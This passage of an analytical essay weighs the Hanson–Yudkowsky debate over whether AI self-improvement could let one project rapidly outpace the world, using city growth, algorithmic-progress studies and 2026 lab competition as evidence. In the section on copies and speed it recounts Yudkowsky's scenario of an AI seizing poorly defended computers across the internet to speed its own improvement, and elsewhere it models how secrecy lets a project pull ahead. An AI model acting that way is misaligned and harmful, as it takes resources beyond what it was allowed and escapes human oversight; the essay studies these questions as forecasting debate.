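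They then trained networks of increasing size, including LSTMs, the type that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM at an easy accuracy target and 29 times less at a harder one. Extended to the largest training runs of 2023, their estimates look like this:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
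| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.)

Two changes account for 88% of the total, which closely fits Yudkowsky's view that progress is lumpy. The better balance between model size and data especially weakens the comparison with cities. It came from more carefully fitting the curve that relates performance to size and data, and developers could use it to train better models. City planners have gained nothing comparable from urban scaling.

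However, the gains arrived gradually. The transformer was a modest improvement on small machines and became a huge one as developers spent more on computation. The same series of newer models seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but does not improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case that amounts to C = min(A, T), where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computation used in training. A leap in A then achieves little until T catches up, so an insight of this kind would not let a small project overtake the world in a week.

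The 352 figure is shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, from tiny experiments to frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, although they found that the two big changes still made up most of the total when the difference in scaling was varied by 25% either way.

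Their experiments leave out training data, which supplies much of the detail. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han tested this in September 2026 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one model design and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a good design did not need one particular collection of text. This is some evidence against Hanson's picture of parts so interdependent that nobody can safely change one.

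Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably matters less for large models, and that new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Their result does not contradict the table, since they also worked at small scale. The transformer was introduced before the period they studied.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide differences in benchmark scores among computation, progress shared by the whole field, and the skill of each developer. For the best models, computation explained 80% to 90% of performance. Computation grew nearly 5,000-fold from the top model of the first year to the top model of the last, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. The best models of those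 years therefore owed little to either secret theory or painstaking craft. Technique mattered far more among small models, and even within one company some models used computation about 40 times as efficiently as others.

Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from Gundlach and colleagues. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that apart from the transformer and the better balance, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of ten since 2018. He concludes that researchers get close to the limit of a new approach quickly, so a future approach might also reach its full power quickly. He admits this is weak evidence, and one of his own examples shows that small steps can add up. Matching GPT-2, a model from 2019, now costs about $73 instead of $43,000. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering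 2.5 and data 8.

### Details that nobody has to know

Hanson argued that minds must improve gradually because nobody knows enough to redesign so many interdependent parts at once. But a developer can change a neural network's architecture without redesigning the parts by hand, because training can start again from random numbers and fit billions of parameters to each other within months. A city planner has no comparable way to work out the details of a new plan, since people work out a city's details by living and trading there.

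So a finished mind could rest on many details and sudden progress could still be possible. The details would rule out sudden progress only if they were slow to collect, as they are in cities and were for Cyc. This seems to me the most serious problem that modern AI raises for the analogy.

Learning still requires data and computation. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, and selection can only improve so much. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for data would slow an explosion but not stop it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have helped someone with a very small computing budget by a factor of only about 20, compared with thousands for the largest developers. A new insight of the same kind would therefore mostly help projects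 that already own data centres, and would do little for one that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources.

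## How far an AI project resembles a city

Some commenters on *Is The City-ularity Near?* in 2010 thought that an AI project might achieve runaway growth where a city couldn't, even if minds are as full of details as cities. One wrote that cities lack the property that makes AI dangerous, "cheap, strongly self-reinforcing replication", and cited differences in what cities and AI need to grow.

### Buildings, residents and designers

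The commenter argued that a perfect plan for a city is useless until somebody moves millions of tons of material, whereas building an AI requires rearranging only a little matter. A failed city also wastes a fortune, so builders try even good ideas a few at a time, while AI developers can take bolder steps.

A city also needs residents, so even a much better New York would fill slowly, as Songdo has, and its founders would get rich slowly. Another commenter thought this was the biggest difference, since an AI can work without attracting millions of people, and added that readers can't easily keep it from affecting their intuitions. The complaint is fair, since people who laugh at the city-ularity may be picturing empty apartment blocks rather than considering whether a powerful theory of cities could exist.

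A reply addressed to "Karl" defended the comparison on the grounds that an AI design also achieves nothing until it runs on hardware and many people bring it their problems, so by itself it is "no more useful than a mere design for a better city." The point about hardware has held up, because training a leading model now takes data centres that few companies can afford. But a developer can load a better model onto existing machines in hours, whereas nobody could replace New York's street plan that quickly. The point about users is weaker. Users bring in money and show developers what to fix, but an AI that mainly improves AI can supply that feedback through its own work, so the project can do without outside users until its funding runs out.

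The first commenter also argued that living in a better city does little to improve the thinking of the people who design cities. By Bettencourt and colleagues' patent figures, a city ten times as large files only about 1.9 times as many patents per head, and few of those patents concern cities. In an AI project, the AI can do the research that improves it, and this difference clearly favours Yudkowsky.

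Yudkowsky answered the city argument in 2011, when he debated Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. In the transcript they reprint, Hanson imagined building a city in the desert with a better layout than New York's and inviting the world to move in. He predicted that few would come, because a city is good when many people are there doing many specific things. Yudkowsky replied that everyone we have ever dealt with has essentially the same brain architecture, so we rarely see how much architecture matters, and he again used the chimpanzee as his example. It is unclear whether he also replied in the comments on Hanson's blog, which no longer shows who wrote the old ones.

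This answer is about minds and does not refute Hanson's claim about cities. But the desert city is no better a test of that claim than Songdo, because few people would move there however good its layout was.

### Copies, speed and spare machines

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of December 2008, Yudkowsky had already described ways for an AI to grow that no city has. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to carry out the improvements it had in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might let it improve only ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. That is not yet a foom. His case depended on the improvements that followed, which would be worth more because each would apply to all the new machines.

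There are no empty cities in which to carry out a better city plan, whereas better AI software could run on computers that already exist. That advantage is probably smaller than it looked in 2008. Leading models need specialised chips with very fast connections between them, so millions of hijacked home computers would help little. Renting chips is more realistic, but rival developers bid for the same ones.

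Speed is another difference. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that a program that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson answered that lots of people have such machines in their basements. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his later summary of the debate, he ruled out silicon and self-modifiable code as reasons for one project to pull ahead, since all the competing teams have them.

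That is a good reply about locality, but teams may not get the same benefit at the same time. The first team with an AI that can do AI research gets the speed and the copies while its rivals still depend on people. A commenter under Hanson's summary illustrated this with numbers. If the best human researcher has H insights a week, the first machine to do better might have 10H or 100H. A single machine at 10H would do the work of ten excellent researchers, which is not enough for a lab to overtake a field of thousands. Thousands of copies might be enough, and the limit would then be how much of the world's computing power the project controls.

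Yudkowsky doubted that many minds add up to one larger mind, just as four chimpanzees don't add up to a human. He argued that a thousand scientists who have read a whole field between them can't connect its ideas as directly as one scientist who has read all of it, even if they talk to each other, because people exchange thoughts slowly, in words. If he is right, a city is a poor model for a single large AI. But his argument also implies that copying is less valuable to an AI project, since a million copies of a model would be many separate minds rather than one larger one.

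Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think groups matter most and liken growing AI to a city. They find an intelligence explosion already under way in the debates inside reasoning models, in people who work with AI, and in groups of agents that split and collaborate. This gives Hanson limited support, because AI could grow like a city and still belong to a single project. Copies of a model inside one company work for that company and can't leave, whereas a city's residents have their own plans and can take their ideas elsewhere.

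### Whether rivals can copy the leader

In Hanson's reading of history, whether one group takes over depends on how easily others can copy it. He counts three jumps in the world's growth rate, which came with humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely, because other species couldn't learn what humans knew. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through neighbours who copied them and intermarried. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world. So Hanson expected the next jump to be worldwide too, unless knowledge passes between AI projects as poorly as it passed between humans and chimpanzees.

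Yudkowsky thought improvements might spread very poorly between AI projects. His *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* noted that AI programs of the time shared almost nothing they had learned. Developers could obtain examples for a program to learn from, but not the knowledge another program had already learned. Even two AIs running identical code would store what they had separately learned about apples in different forms. AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange improvements, so improvements would stay in the project that made them. Biological humans couldn't adopt them at all.

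Yudkowsky was right about the internals of AI systems, since nobody can usefully copy a block of learned numbers from one language model into another of a different shape. But developers share knowledge in other ways. Nearly all of them use the transformer, many of their techniques get published or leak, and they hire each other's staff. They can train a new model on a stronger model's answers, because ordinary text can carry much of what a model has learned. Several companies also release complete trained models for anyone to download and adapt. Hanson predicted in 2011 that economic pressure would produce shared standards, as it did among carmakers, filling stations and repair shops. His prediction describes the industry better than Yudkowsky's expectation of a one-of-a-kind prototype.

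A lab can still try to keep its work secret, including how it trained a private model, whereas anyone can walk around a city and copy what works. Hanson replied that a secretive lab would also learn less from others. Software companies in Silicon Valley accept that departing employees will take secrets to the neighbours, because they learn the neighbours' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky saw no groups of companies trading research with each other and keeping it from everyone else. He joked that his own institute would keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

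An AI project could read everything and publish nothing, gaining from other people's work while giving them little in return, which a city can hardly do. Theft could defeat the project's strategy, though not necessarily in time. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model, but the company stays ahead because it has more computing power.

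### What a small project would need

When Hanson read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, he asked what would let one small project innovate so much faster than everyone else combined. Better software helps people write better software, but if this works nearly as well outside the project as inside it, the project gains little advantage. Isolating the project would stop others from building on its results, but would also deprive it of revenue. Hanson compared the scenario to what somebody in the year 1000 might picture on hearing that "industry" is coming, with a blacksmith forging it alone and then waving it about in the town square.

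An illustration shows how large the advantage has to be. Suppose a project starts with 1% of the capacity of the rest of the world. It draws level once it has doubled about 6.6 more times than the rest, because 2^6.6 is about 100. If the project doubles every p months and the rest of the world every r months, this takes

log₂(100) / (1/p − 1/r) months.

If the project grows twice as fast as everyone else, doubling every 3 months while they double every 6, it needs about 40 months to draw level with them, which gives them more than three years to react. To draw level in about 2 months, it would have to double every 0.3 months, twenty times as fast as everyone else.

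Others can soon use part of the project's improvement, and this spillover lengthens both times. If the rest of the world matches a fixed share s of the project's growth advantage, the time to draw level is the original time divided by (1 − s).

| Share of the advantage that others match | Project doubles every 3 months | Project doubles every 0.3 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 months | 2.1 months |
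| Half | 80 months | 4.2 months |
| Nine-tenths | 33 years | 21 months |
| All | never | never |

With nine-tenths spillover in the faster case, the rest of the world would also double about every ten days. Life would change beyond recognition, but the project would be only a small part of the change for most of that time, so growth can be this fast without being mainly local.

Rivals may also copy all of the project's techniques after a delay. Suppose they have a hundred times its resources, and all of its growth comes from better techniques. To catch up, the project must double 6.6 times within that delay. Faster growth therefore reduces the secrecy it needs. A project that doubles every 3 months must keep each technique secret for about 20 months, but one that doubles every 0.3 months needs only about 2 months.

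The growth rates here are assumptions, so the illustration can't settle Hanson's question. Settling it would require identifying an advantage that is both very large and hard to copy quickly. Hanson gave one possible example, a brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular scanned brain. An emulation that is almost right is useless, while a working one can do whatever the original person could. Yudkowsky compared this to dialing a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't reach 90% of the person. If computing were already cheap when the first team succeeded, that team could run many fast copies at once, but Hanson thought computing would probably still be too expensive by then. Cities have no such threshold, because half a city is still useful, and so far language models have also been useful long before they were finished.

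### Speed and locality in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the loop that Yudkowsky described has partly closed, although writing code is only one part of research. This is weak evidence for a local explosion, because several labs are doing it at once and selling similar models to everyone else who writes software.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. This growth is much faster than that of the world economy, which took about fifteen years to double when Hanson wrote in 2014. At this pace, time horizons grow by about 5% a week, which is still far too slow for a takeoff within weeks. The figure doesn't show whether progress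 is local, because it describes the best models regardless of who makes them.

The race between developers is better evidence on that point. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Within days, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. No public lead looks like a local explosion. But the leading labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so a tie between public models doesn't rule out a growing gap between the unreleased ones. These labs also start with more than a tiny share of the world's resources. If one of them pulled far ahead, Hanson would have been wrong about the danger of a single winner, but still right that no small team in a basement could do it.

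In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, though possible, that researchers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability without the AI driving its own progress, and he said this would count against him "to some degree". He ruled out the possibility that such an AI would then pass the level of a very smart human and keep improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. Today's models beat the best people at some tasks, including parts of mathematics, and progress has been fast but continuous, so the first outcome has more or less happened. It is too early to say the same of the second, because AI is only beginning to take over AI research.

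People disagree about how much that will speed things up. Noah Smith reviews the arguments in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), though he doubts that this is the right debate to have. Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability produces a smaller gain in speed, and that further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. He also thinks swarms of AI agents achieve less than many people believe, which is close to what Yudkowsky said about chimpanzees. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but that each step costs more than the last.

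On the other side, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of an acceleration that began in late 2025. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though not of all progress. The estimate depends on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He argues that in both fields a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times.

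Most of these arguments are about speed, since diminishing returns would slow every lab and easily checked research would help them all. Naam's argument about cost also affects locality, and it partly supports each side. If every step takes much more money and computation, small projects drop out, and the few that remain become very large. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, with research playing a smaller part. If so, the gains would be spread over thousands of companies, as Hanson expects.

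Hanson's forecast is slower than Patel's. In passages quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth and expects the next transition to take roughly a decade, perhaps with an even faster one a year or two later. He thinks a decade is enough for ordinary software testing to reveal whether AI systems are going wrong. The essay objects that a trend can't settle such a question, just as it couldn't settle whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. The objection has some merit, because three jumps are very few to extrapolate from. But Hanson's argument about spillover doesn't depend on the trend, and the close race between the leading labs is better evidence for that argument than his growth tables are.
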